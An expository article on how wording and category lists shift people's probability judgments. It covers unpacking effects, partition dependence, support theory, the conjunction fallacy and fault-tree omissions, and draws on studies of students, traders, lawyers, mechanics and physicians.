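# Unpacking effects and partition dependence in judgments of small probabilities

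## What it means for a probability to depend on the question

Unpacking effects and partition dependence are two ways in which people's probability judgments change with the wording or layout of the question, although the event stays the same. In an unpacking effect, people who hear the parts of an event listed usually rate it as more probable than people who hear only its general name. In partition dependence, people who divide probability among several categories tend toward giving each an equal share.

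Psychologists have known of the first effect since the 1970s. Liu, Wang and Sun (2015), in *The unpacking effect in decision making and judgment*, reviewed two decades of work on it and found it among both experts and lay people, in fields including medicine and law. Both effects matter most when someone must estimate a probability without a record of frequencies, such as the probability of a war between two particular countries or of a disaster caused by artificial intelligence.

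### Judged probability and additivity

A judged probability is the number a person states for how likely an event is. It is distinct from the event's true frequency, which often nobody can measure. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that people who know different things may reasonably give different probabilities for the same event, so no single value is correct for everyone. Probability theory requires only that each person's probabilities be consistent with one another.

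The most important limit is additivity, which requires the probability of an event to equal the sum of the probabilities of its mutually exclusive parts. Two dice can total ten in three ways (4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4) out of thirty-six, so the probability of a ten is three thirty-sixths, or one in twelve. The rule also applies to a single case whose possibilities are not equally likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed.

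A partition is a division of all the possibilities into categories that exclude one another and together cover everything. "Married, bachelor, divorced, widowed" is a partition of the man's marital status. Most real partitions can't list everything, so they end with a catch-all such as "all other causes", which is the residual. (Some authors use the word more widely, for everything other than the one hypothesis under discussion.)

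Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, because someone who bets on them at different probabilities can be made to lose money. "Unmarried" and "a bachelor, divorced or widowed" describe exactly the same men. Suppose someone gives the first a probability of 40 percent and the second 50 percent, and is willing to trade at those prices. She will sell for $40 a ticket that pays $100 if a man is unmarried, and buy for $50 a ticket that pays $100 if he is a bachelor, divorced or widowed. The payouts cancel whether or not he is married, so she loses $10.

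One objection is that the longer description may remind her of men she had forgotten, such as widowers. That is a good reason to change her estimate, but the new number should then apply to both descriptions, since they refer to the same men. A gap between the two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. The lower number may come from forgetting real possibilities, or the higher one from dwelling on them too much.

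### Naming the parts and changing the categories

Suppose a friend is forty minutes late for dinner, and the delay has exactly one of five causes: traffic, a cancelled train, some other travel trouble, work, or anything else. The five causes form a partition, with "anything else" as the residual. The percentages in this example are invented.

Suppose one group of people judges the probability that the cause is "travel trouble", and a second group judges the probability that it is "traffic, a cancelled train or some other travel trouble". The first description is packed, because it names the event as a whole. The second is an unpacked description of the same event. If the first group's average is 50 percent and the second group's is 60 percent, the difference is an unpacking effect, a change in an event's judged probability that comes from naming its parts.

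This pattern is called implicit subadditivity because people gave the unpacked description a higher number while still judging it as one event. If a third group judged the three kinds of travel trouble one at a time and answered 35, 20 and 15 percent, the parts would sum to 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for the whole. This would be explicit subadditivity, in which parts judged separately sum to more than the event judged as one. Superadditivity is the reverse, in which the whole gets a higher number than its unpacked description or than the sum of its parts.

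Experiments have produced all of these. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" as packed and unpacked descriptions of the same event. In their first experiment, they told 115 Stanford students and staff about imaginary university students, each of whom majored in one of four subjects: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They also mentioned one course that each student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major in a separate question, with a different student's name each time, so they had no prompt to make the answers add up. The four probabilities should total 100 percent, but only 7 of the 115 participants gave totals of 100 percent or less, even though the instructions reminded them that a 35 percent chance of one major means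 a 65 percent chance of some other.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by supposing that people attach probability to descriptions rather than to events. But Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, ran six studies and found that unpacking can often make an event seem less likely. Liu and colleagues still considered the dispute between subadditivity and superadditivity unsettled.

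Judged probabilities can also change when the descriptions stay the same but the categories change. Two groups judge how likely it is that "work" made the friend late, by dividing 100 percentage points among the lines on a form. One group's form has two lines, "work" and "anything else", and the other group's has all five. Someone who has no idea why the friend is late and splits the points evenly gives work 50 percent on the short form and 20 percent on the long one. Psychologists call this equal split the ignorance prior. Most people have some idea, so their answers will differ less between the forms, perhaps 40 and 25 percent. Partition dependence is this tendency of judged probabilities to shift with the number and choice of categories.

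The two effects are easy to confuse because they can produce the same figures. In the "travel trouble" example, someone who splits the points evenly puts 50 percent on travel trouble when the form has two lines, "travel trouble" and "anything else". On the five-line form, travel trouble has three of the lines and gets 60 percent. These are the same figures as in the unpacking example, but here they come only from counting lines. A questionnaire that breaks an event into parts and gives each part its own line both unpacks the event and changes the partition, so the higher total doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

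To isolate the effect of the partition, an experimenter has to change the categories people have in mind without naming any new parts. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) did this with two questions about the weather. Some people judged the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week. That wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday hotter or Sunday not hotter, and an even split gives one half. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of next week will be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, and an even split gives one seventh. Neither question lists the other days, and the same weather makes both statements true, but people's answers leaned toward the even split suggested by the wording they saw.

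Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans recruited online and judged the replication mostly successful. A version of the Sunday question produced the effect again, but more weakly than in 2003. A question about which share price would rise most gave no consistent support for the effect.

Isolating the effect of unpacking is harder. An experimenter can ask for a single number in both conditions and change only the description, for example from "homicide" to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". But the longer description may lead a reader to think in three categories instead of two, so changing the description can also change the partition.

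The two effects also differ in whether one person's answers reveal them. The Stanford participants' totals were visibly too high. In the dinner example, a person whose answers add up to 100 has obeyed additivity on either the two-line or the five-line form, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two forms. Checking that an expert's probabilities sum to 100 percent therefore doesn't protect against partition dependence.

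### The conjunction fallacy

A third, more famous error resembles both of these. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. She is 31, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

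In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a more specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it, though the general event should be judged at least as likely. Unpacking instead describes a single event in two ways, so both descriptions should get the same probability.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 students who rated both statements, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. So the misreading may explain part of the 85 percent, but it doesn't fully explain the fallacy.

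The same rewording lets us compare a description effect with a conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman gave the three statements to different students, who rated each on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). "Bank teller" averaged 3.3, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" averaged 4.5. The rise from 3.3 to 3.9 is purely an effect of description, because the first two statements are true of exactly the same women. This effect closely resembles unpacking, because the longer wording mentions a kind of bank teller that fits Linda. The rise from 3.9 to 4.5 is the conjunction error, because students rated a narrower event as more likely.

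The conjunction error is a stronger violation than explicit subadditivity. Explicit subadditivity requires only that the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole, whereas a conjunction error requires one part alone to exceed the whole. When one part does, the sum of the parts must too, because the remaining parts can't have negative probabilities. The reverse doesn't hold. In the dinner example, the parts summed to 70 and the whole was given 50, but no single part was above 50.

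### Why small probabilities are a hard case

Tversky and Kahneman also tested events more remote than Linda's bank job. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The second event can happen only if the first does, but it received the higher estimate. The table gives this result and two more from the same series. The averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by multiples.

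| Outcome in 1983 | Judged alone | Judged with an added cause | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet diplomatic relations suspended (added: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% | 0.33 | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls 30% (added: dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| North American flood drowns over 1,000 (added: California earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

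The last two columns rank the distortions differently. The flood question has the largest gap in percentage points but the smallest ratio. Which distortion is worst therefore depends on whether one measures absolute error (the gap) or proportional error (the ratio).

The choice of question hardly matters for events of moderate probability. An increase of two percentage points raises an estimate of 40 percent by one twentieth, but it triples an estimate of 1 percent.

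Whether the tripling does any harm depends on how someone uses the number. Suppose a firm can pay $20,000 to rule out a $1 million loss. If the probability of the loss is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10,000 and the protection is not worth buying. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $30,000 and the protection is worth buying. At either 40 or 42 percent, the firm should clearly pay. An error of two percentage points changes the expected loss by $20,000 in both cases, but it reverses the decision only when the probability is small. When probabilities are multiplied together, tripling one of them also triples the product.

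People also get almost no feedback on their estimates of rare events. Someone who assigns a 60 percent probability to events that happen 20 percent of the time expects six out of ten to happen and sees about two, so she has a good chance of noticing the error. If she instead assigns 3 percent a year to an event whose true probability is 1 percent a year, she is wrong by the same factor of three. But there is about a 90 percent chance that the event won't happen in ten years, and that wouldn't surprise her, because her own estimate implies a 74 percent chance of the same outcome.

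Even fifty years without the event would be weak evidence about its annual probability. If the years are comparable, the chance of such a run is about 61 percent when the true annual figure is 1 percent and about 22 percent when it is 3 percent, so the run favors the lower figure by less than three to one. For an event that could happen only once, or that has no precedent, the judge doesn't have even this much evidence. Experience is therefore unlikely to correct her estimate if the wording of a question has tripled it.

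## How support theory turns descriptions into probabilities

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, is the best-known explanation of unpacking effects. According to the theory, a person judges the probability of a described event by forming an impression of how much evidence favors the description and weighing it against her impression of the alternative. She can do this without noticing that two descriptions refer to the same event, so she can easily give them different probabilities.

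### From a description to a number

The theory assigns every description A a positive number, its support s(A), which represents how strong the judge considers the evidence for A. Support may come from data, such as homicide statistics, but it often comes from a mental shortcut. Narens, in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, quotes several of Tversky and Koehler's examples. A judge may decide how likely it is that Bill is an accountant by how closely he resembles the typical accountant, or judge the chance of an oil spill on the east coast by how easily similar accidents come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call availability. Support can also come from an argument, for instance that a guilty man wouldn't have reported the crime.

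The next step is a comparison. Psychologists call the description in question the focal hypothesis, and whatever competes with it the alternative. If exactly one of the two must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of their combined support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "travel trouble" has a support of 10 as the reason the friend is late for dinner, and "some other cause" also has 10. The judged probability of travel trouble is then 10/20, or 50 percent. The unit of support is arbitrary, since doubling both numbers leaves the probability at 50 percent.

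Nothing so far conflicts with ordinary probability. The conflict comes from the theory's assumption about what happens to support when a description names its parts. In another example that Narens quotes, A is "Ann majors in a natural science", B is "Ann majors in a biological science" and C is "Ann majors in a physical science". "B or C" describes the same event as A, but the theory lets their supports differ, in a fixed order:

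s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

The first inequality is implicit subadditivity, stated here in terms of support. It means that naming the parts adds support or leaves it unchanged. The second is explicit subadditivity, which means that the parts receive at least as much total support when the judge considers them separately as when she considers them together. If both were always equalities, the wording would make no difference and judged probabilities would add up as they should.

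### What follows from the formula

Suppose one group judges A against B and a second group, which sees the evidence in the same way, judges B against A. The first answer is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) and the second is s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)). The fractions have the same denominator, so they sum to 1 whatever the supports are, even if people are badly wrong about both A and B.

With three or more possibilities, the alternative to each one is a residual. For the imaginary students whose majors were economics, political science, psychology or sociology, suppose the evidence gives each major a support of 1. If "not economics" had the full support of the other three majors, its support would be 3, and economics would get a probability of 1/4, or 25 percent. The four majors would then total 100 percent. But "not economics" is a packed description. If packing halves its support to 1.5, economics gets 1/2.5,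 or 40 percent. So does every other major when judged against its own residual, and the total is 160 percent.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let S be the combined support of all the possibilities. When someone judges one possibility, the residual has at most the combined support of its components, so the denominator is at most S. Each judged probability is therefore at least that possibility's support divided by S. These minimum values sum to exactly 1, so the total exceeds 1 if any residual has less support than its components combined.

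A third consequence is that a questioner can raise or lower an event's judged probability, without adding any facts, by unpacking either the event or its alternative. In the dinner example, suppose that unpacking "travel trouble" into "traffic, a cancelled train or some other travel trouble" raises its support from 10 to 15. Its judged probability then rises from 50 percent to 15/25, or 60 percent. If the question instead unpacks the alternative, "some other cause", into "work, a family matter or some other cause", and this raises the alternative's support from 10 to 15, the judged probability of travel trouble falls to 10/25, or 40 percent. Unpacking both brings it back to 50 percent.

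These predictions set the theory apart from older proposals that also abandoned additivity. Koehler and colleagues point out that Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions implies totals of 1 or less, but the totals in their experiment with the four majors exceeded 1. The evidence for the prediction about two complementary judgments is more mixed. It has held in many studies, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some pairs that summed to more than 1 and others that summed to less.

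### Causes of death

In the best-known test in *Support Theory*, 120 Stanford undergraduates made judgments about causes of death in the United States. Half judged the probability that various causes had killed a person picked at random from everyone who had died the previous year. The other half estimated the percentage of all deaths due to each cause. Some participants saw "natural causes" as a single item, while others saw heart disease, cancer and other natural causes as three separate items. Nobody judged both versions.

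On average, the participants who judged the single person gave "natural causes" a probability of 58 percent. Those given the longer list assigned 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, a total of 73 percent, which is about a quarter higher. The gap was smaller among the students who estimated percentages of deaths, and Tversky and Koehler concluded that subadditivity is stronger for probabilities than for frequencies.

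Students who saw the longer list gave heart disease and cancer a combined 40 percent, and gave "other natural causes", which had its own line, 33 percent. If the two diseases also accounted for 40 points of the packed estimate of 58 percent, only 18 percent was left for every other natural cause. Much of the extra probability therefore came from the part of the category that the longer list left vague, which is hard to explain if naming the two diseases was the only reason the total rose.

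About nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the higher estimate was more accurate here, but only by luck. Unpacking raises an estimate whether or not it was too low. Unnatural deaths make up roughly the remaining tenth, and if an estimate of their share were already too high, the same increase of a quarter would make it less accurate.

### One longer description or several questions

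The longer list in the causes-of-death study both named the parts of the category and required three estimates instead of one. Under the 1994 version of the theory, the whole increase had to come from naming the parts, because the theory assumed that the support of "B or C" equals the support of B plus the support of C.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky dropped that assumption in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997), after comparing three ways of asking about the same event. For example, people can be asked for the probability of "homicide", of "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", or of each of those two kinds of homicide separately. Comparing the first two judgments tests for implicit subadditivity, and comparing the second with the sum of the separate judgments tests for explicit subadditivity. Rottenstreich and Tversky found both kinds in judgments about homicides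 and trial verdicts.

They also explained the two increases differently. They attributed the first to naming the parts, which makes instances easier to bring to mind. They proposed two mechanisms for the second. A person who reads "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" may mentally merge the two back into "homicide" and lose some of what the longer wording added, which they called repacking. Or she may anchor on her estimate for one part and raise it too little to account for the other. Someone who answers two separate questions has no opportunity to do either.

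Narens describes the gap between a whole and the sum of its separately judged parts as large and robust, and considers the evidence for the purely implicit increase much weaker. A forecaster who gives one number for a long description of a disaster is therefore exposed mainly to the weaker effect, while one who estimates five kinds of disaster separately and adds the estimates is exposed to the stronger one.

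### Why packing reduces support

Tversky and Koehler offered two reasons why a packed description might have less support. First, a list may remind the judge of possibilities that she had overlooked. She may not think of pneumonia when she hears "natural causes", but she recognizes it when someone mentions it. Narens bases his own mathematical version of the theory on this difference between recall and recognition. Second, a possibility that she already knows about may become more salient, and so count for more, when the question mentions it.

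Memory can't be the whole explanation. Koehler and colleagues told participants at the start that every student majored in one of four subjects, and named all four. Participants were unlikely to forget one of the subjects, yet nearly everyone's totals were too high. People can apparently know the full list of alternatives and still not go through it when they judge one item against "everything else".

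A smaller finding from the same experiment suggests what they do instead. A separate group of 46 Stanford students rated, from 0 to 10, how closely various courses were related to each of the four majors and to the social sciences as a whole. For French literature, the ratings ran from 1.72 for economics to 3.50 for sociology. The rating for the social sciences as a whole was 3.36, close to the top of that range. Modern physics and Western civilization followed the same pattern, though statistics didn't. Koehler and colleagues suggest that people rated the broad category by thinking of its best-fitting member. If support works in the same way, the other members of a packed category add very little, and "not economics" gets about as much support as the strongest rival major would have had alone. (Ratings of relatedness don't have to add up, so the students made no mistake here.)

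### The enhancement effect

A convenient way to measure the loss is to write the support of a residual as a fraction w of the combined support of its components. No support is lost when w = 1, and half is lost when w = 0.5, as in the example where the probabilities added up to 160 percent.

If w were the same for every question, the theory would make an odd prediction. Suppose new evidence doubles the support of all four majors. Every numerator and every denominator doubles, so no judged probability changes. Koehler and colleagues expected something else. When the evidence for psychology is strong, they reasoned, people have little reason to go through the other majors one by one. When it is weak, people ask what else the student might be studying. The residual should therefore lose more support when the focal hypothesis is strong, and they proposed a simple formula for this, with b as a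 positive constant:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

Let b be 0.1 and let all four majors have equal support. If that support is 1, w is 0.9, the residual has 2.7, and each major gets 1/3.7, or 27 percent. The total is 108 percent. If the support of every major rises to 5, w falls to 0.5, the residual has 7.5, and each major gets 5/12.5, or 40 percent, for a total of 160 percent. Evidence that does nothing to separate the four majors has raised all four. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. (The formula can only be an approximation over a limited range, since w would reach zero at a support of 10.)

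The experiment tested this by varying the one course that each imaginary student had taken. Statistics and Western civilization are typical courses for a social scientist, while French literature and modern physics are not. The raters agreed, giving average relatedness scores across the four majors of 7.3 for statistics, 6.5 for Western civilization, 2.8 for French literature and 2.0 for physics. The totals were clearly higher for the two typical courses, although the course should make no difference to the total.

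The separate ratings matter because a researcher could otherwise infer support from the probabilities themselves, and a theory fitted that way explains little. Koehler and colleagues first measured support by asking different people a different question, then used those ratings to predict the probabilities. They admit that relatedness stands in for support only if participants judged a student's major by how well the course fitted it.

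In *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, Brenner and Koehler (1999) describe a crime story with five possible suspects in which the effect also appeared. In one version the evidence barely implicated any suspect, and in the other it implicated all of them more strongly. The suspects' judged probabilities of guilt added up to more in the second version, although the number of murderers was the same.

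### Weighing each alternative separately

A single weight for the whole residual can't show which alternatives people neglect. Brenner and Koehler therefore gave each component a weight of its own, which they call a local weight. One of their examples is an election with a popular incumbent, I, and three challengers whose support is high, medium and low (H, M and L). When someone judges the incumbent's chances, the support for "not I" is:

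s(not I) = w(H) × s(H) + w(M) × s(M) + w(L) × s(L)

The weights may change from one candidate to another. When judging the incumbent's chances, a voter may think only of reasons he could lose, such as a rumor about his business dealings, and hardly consider who would beat him. When judging the chances of L, the weakest challenger, she is more likely to consider each of the other candidates, because each is an obvious reason L will not win.

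The size of this difference matters a great deal for small probabilities. In an invented example, the four candidates have supports of 6, 4, 3 and 1, which total 14. The weights in the table are also invented.

| Weight of each rival in the residual | Incumbent's judged probability | Weakest challenger's judged probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for both candidates (no loss of support) | 43% | 7% |
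| 0.5 for both candidates | 60% | 13% |
| 0.5 for the incumbent, 0.9 for the challenger | 60% | 8% |

A constant weight of 0.5 multiplies the incumbent's probability by 1.4 but nearly doubles the challenger's. The incumbent has less room to rise because no probability can exceed 100 percent. If people consider the rivals more carefully when the focal candidate is weak, as in the last row, most of the challenger's inflation disappears. The theory's core assumptions are compatible with either pattern, so only experiments can show which one occurs.

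Brenner and Koehler ran four experiments and found that local weights depended on both the component and the residual that contained it. A linear model of the weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the probability judgments. Good fit alone would be weak evidence, because a four-way race has twelve local weights, enough to fit almost any data. Their tests of general regularities among the weights, such as whether every rival counts for less when the focal candidate is strong, are more informative. As they stress, these regularities are additions to support theory, which could hold without them.

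### Whether expertise protects

Options traders make their living by pricing uncertain events, so they have more at stake and more relevant knowledge than students judging strangers' majors. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) asked professional traders for the probability that Microsoft's share price would close within a particular range on a future date. According to Narens, when four ranges covered every possible price and the traders judged each one separately, their probabilities typically summed to about 150 percent. With only two ranges, the sum was about 98 percent.

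If the four ranges had equal support, a total of 150 percent means 37.5 percent for each, and the formula gives a weight of about 0.56. When traders judged one range, the other three carried little more than half the support they should have had. The traders can't have forgotten that the price might close in another range, so this looks like another failure of attention.

The traders also priced bets. When the odds were stated, their prices matched the bets' expected value, such as $25 for a one-in-four chance of $100. When the payoff depended on future share prices and they had to judge the odds themselves, their prices violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. An event affected the price more when it made an impossible payoff possible than when it made a possible payoff somewhat more likely. Fox and colleagues attributed this to the traders' subadditive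 judgments of how likely the events were.

Lawyers show the same pattern. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, Fox and Birke (2002) ran six studies on practicing attorneys. In November 1997 they recruited 200 attorneys, with a median of 17 years' experience, at a national meeting of the American Bar Association and asked about Paula Jones's sexual harassment case against President Clinton. The case could end in a verdict or in some other way, which covered four specific outcomes. Each attorney judged one of the six outcomes below, chosen at random. Narens reports the median judgments.

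| Outcome | In the two-way division | In the five-way division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | 20% | 20% |
| Any outcome other than a verdict | 75% | – |
| Settlement | – | 85% |
| Dismissal by a judge | – | 25% |
| Immunity granted by legislation | – | 0% |
| Withdrawal of the claim | – | 19% |
| Total | 95% | 149% |

The 149 percent needs some caution, because medians don't have to add up even when every individual is consistent. Comparing two lines in the table avoids this problem. A settlement is one of the outcomes other than a verdict, so a consistent attorney can't consider a settlement more likely than the whole category. In a group of consistent attorneys, the median for settlement can't be higher either. But the median was 85 percent for settlement and 75 percent for all outcomes other than a verdict. If the attorneys were consistent, the only explanation is that chance put different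 kinds of attorney in the two groups, each of which had only about 33 members if the split was even.

Three of the six studies tested the sums of separate judgments, and two others tested for implicit subadditivity and found it. The last study, on advice about settlement offers, showed that the effect extends to decisions as well as probability judgments. Detailing the ways a side could win made rejecting the offer more attractive, while detailing the ways it could lose favored accepting it.

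Physicians' probabilities are subadditive too. These results show that the effect can persist after seventeen years of practice and in people who price uncertainty for a living. They don't show that experts are as prone to it as novices, because that would require asking both groups the same question about a subject on which they differ in experience.

### Whether a list is a hint

One objection is that giving a higher estimate when specific causes are named can be reasonable. People usually mention things for a reason, so a participant who reads "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" may suppose that the researcher named those diseases because they are common. She would then be raising her estimate because she had learned something from the question, or believed she had.

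Tversky and Koehler designed a study to remove the hint. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of American married couples with exactly that many children. Someone whose number ended in 3 estimated the percentage with three children. Participants knew that their telephone number determined the question, so the choice of question gave them no information about families. The estimates for zero to nine children should have totaled at most 100 percent, but they totaled well over that.

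Further evidence comes from questions with only two possible answers, which Brenner and Koehler use to argue against a general bias toward whatever the question mentions. If people took being asked about something as a sign that it was likely, they would overrate A when asked about A and B when asked about B, and the two answers would sum to more than 1. The traders' 98 percent and the attorneys' 95 percent fit this argument well.

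But both replies concern questions about one possibility at a time. The telephone study shows that people overrate a single item against a packed residual even when the item is chosen by chance. It doesn't test whether people read a list inside a description as a hint. The objection is therefore strongest against implicit subadditivity, for which the evidence was already weaker.

In *Generating Support*, Eva and Brooks (1999) develop a more careful version of this explanation. They argue that people seldom go through the alternatives and instead rely on a general impression of how many there are. Most people asked how likely it is that Russia has the world's largest prison could list plenty of other countries, but they don't. On this view, naming three diseases makes "natural causes" seem a larger category, and it is rational to give a larger category a higher probability.

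In one study, medical and technology students read case histories from their own fields and judged possible diagnoses. Their rating of a diagnosis fell when the list named more of its competitors, even ones that experts considered implausible, and it fell further when the competitors were likely. Eva and Brooks argue that if memory and salience were the only causes, likely competitors should have the least effect, because students would think of them unaided.

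Support theory can also predict that likely competitors have the larger effect, if people discount all unnamed competitors by the same factor. Suppose that naming a competitor raises its weight in the residual from 0.5 to 1. Naming a competitor with a support of 6 then adds 3 to the residual, while naming one with a support of 1 adds only 0.5. A better test would borrow the idea of the telephone digit and have each participant roll a die to decide which causes of death the question will name, then give a single probability for natural causes as a whole. If that probability still rose with the number of causes named, it would be hard to argue that people were taking a hint from the researcher.

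## What happens to causes left in "everything else"

The "everything else" category in a list of causes has to cover both the causes that the list's author deliberately left out and those the author never thought of. Support theory predicts that people will assign this category too little probability. Sixteen years before Tversky and Koehler published the theory, experiments had already shown that people do this.

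When people overlook some of the causes in "everything else", they give it too little probability, and the effect depends on the question. If they must divide 100 percent among the causes on a form, the missing probability goes to the named causes, which then look more important than they should. If they are asked how likely the event is to happen at all, the missing probability isn't added to any other cause, so the event seems less likely.

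### A car that will not start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to trace a failure to its possible causes, with one branch for each group of causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how a tree's structure affects people's judgments, using a tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Most listed specific faults, such as headlights left on or a broken fan belt under "battery". A seventh branch covered all other problems.

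College students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and divided the 100 among the branches. The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. One group of 93 saw the full tree, and another of 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, so every fault in those branches belonged under "all other problems".

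*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students who saw the full tree put 8 percent of the failures under "other" and 39 percent under the three branches that the pruned tree lacked. If pruning had not changed what people believed, "other" should have risen to 47 percent, but it rose to only 14 percent. A third group of 26 saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. In that group, "other" should have received 61 percent but received 23 percent.

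The missing points went to the branches that remained. In the first pruned tree, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent and the fuel system's from 19 to 31. Deleting the three missing branches from the full tree and scaling up the rest to total 100 would give 43 percent for the battery, 32 for fuel, 12 for the engine and 13 for "other". The students' averages were almost the same, at 43, 31, 12 and 14. On average, they answered as though starting, ignition and mischief problems didn't exist. The group with the other pruned tree did a little better, giving "other" 23 percent when the same calculation gives 17.

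Fischhoff and his coauthors repeated the test with professional mechanics who had an average of about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and sixteen saw the first pruned tree. The table's last row combines "other" with the starting, ignition and mischief branches so that the columns are comparable.

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
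| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Everything else | 47% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics moved about 40 percent of the missing branches' share into "other", while the students with the same tree moved about 16 percent. By these figures, the mechanics did a little better than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. But there were so few mechanics that the difference could be chance, and they still gave "everything else" only half of the share it should have had.

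A second study replicated the result and also had people estimate how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. People who had seen a pruned tree gave lower estimates than people who had seen the full one. This matters more for risk analysis than the first result, because leaving a hazard off a diagram may lower people's estimates of the total danger. People are also unlikely to notice the omission, since cutting large sections from the tree had little effect on how complete they thought it was.

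### Three explanations for the shortfall

The simplest explanation is availability. A student who doesn't see the ignition system on the diagram doesn't think of it, so they don't count it when estimating the probability of "other". Dubé-Rioux and Russo argued for this explanation in a 1988 study of professionals.

In the same year, Hirt and Castellan pointed to the boundaries between the categories. Suppose a student remembers that a starter motor may get no current, but sees no branch for the starting system. She may reasonably count this as a battery problem, especially as the battery branch included loose and corroded terminals. The "correct" figure of 47 percent for "other" is then too high, because it is right only if the remaining branches mean the same thing in both trees.

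Ambiguity can explain part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. Of the 39 points that should have moved to "other", about 33 didn't. Ambiguity could account for all 33 only if people regarded about five-sixths of starting, ignition and mischief problems as battery, fuel or engine problems. They might count some ignition faults as battery trouble, but most mischief doesn't seem to fit any of those categories.

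A third possibility is that people trusted whoever wrote the list. The instructions described the named categories as "major deficiencies", so a student who knew little about cars could infer that anything missing was minor. If so, giving "other" a small share was a reasonable response to a misleading list. This explanation fits the mechanics less well, since they knew from their own work how often ignition systems fail.

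Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations in one experiment. They varied the credibility of the story behind the fault tree, isolated availability by looking separately at which causes people could think of, and measured ambiguity by looking at how people sorted causes into categories. Biased availability was a broad threat to the validity of the estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem wherever the tree's designer couldn't remove it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the shortfall to credibility.

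That is fairly good evidence against the third explanation, at least for fault trees, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the form itself. An equal split gives each line 14 percent on a seven-line form and 25 percent on a four-line form, so anyone who leans toward equal shares will give every remaining line a higher probability when branches disappear, as the students did. If the students leaned that way, they would have moved too little into "other" even if they could remember every cause of a breakdown.

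### Physicians

Forgetting is a less convincing explanation when the people judging are doctors and the missing causes are common diseases. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old actress who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for twelve hours and whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, pelvic inflammatory disease and pyelonephritis, a kidney infection. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should total 100 percent.

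Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. Those who saw the long list gave a total of 69 percent to the three added diseases and "none of the above". The extra 19 points came mostly from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31 percent to 16. Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the long list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked or made familiar ones more salient. Few doctors would forget appendicitis when the pain is in exactly that place, so salience probably explains much of the increase.

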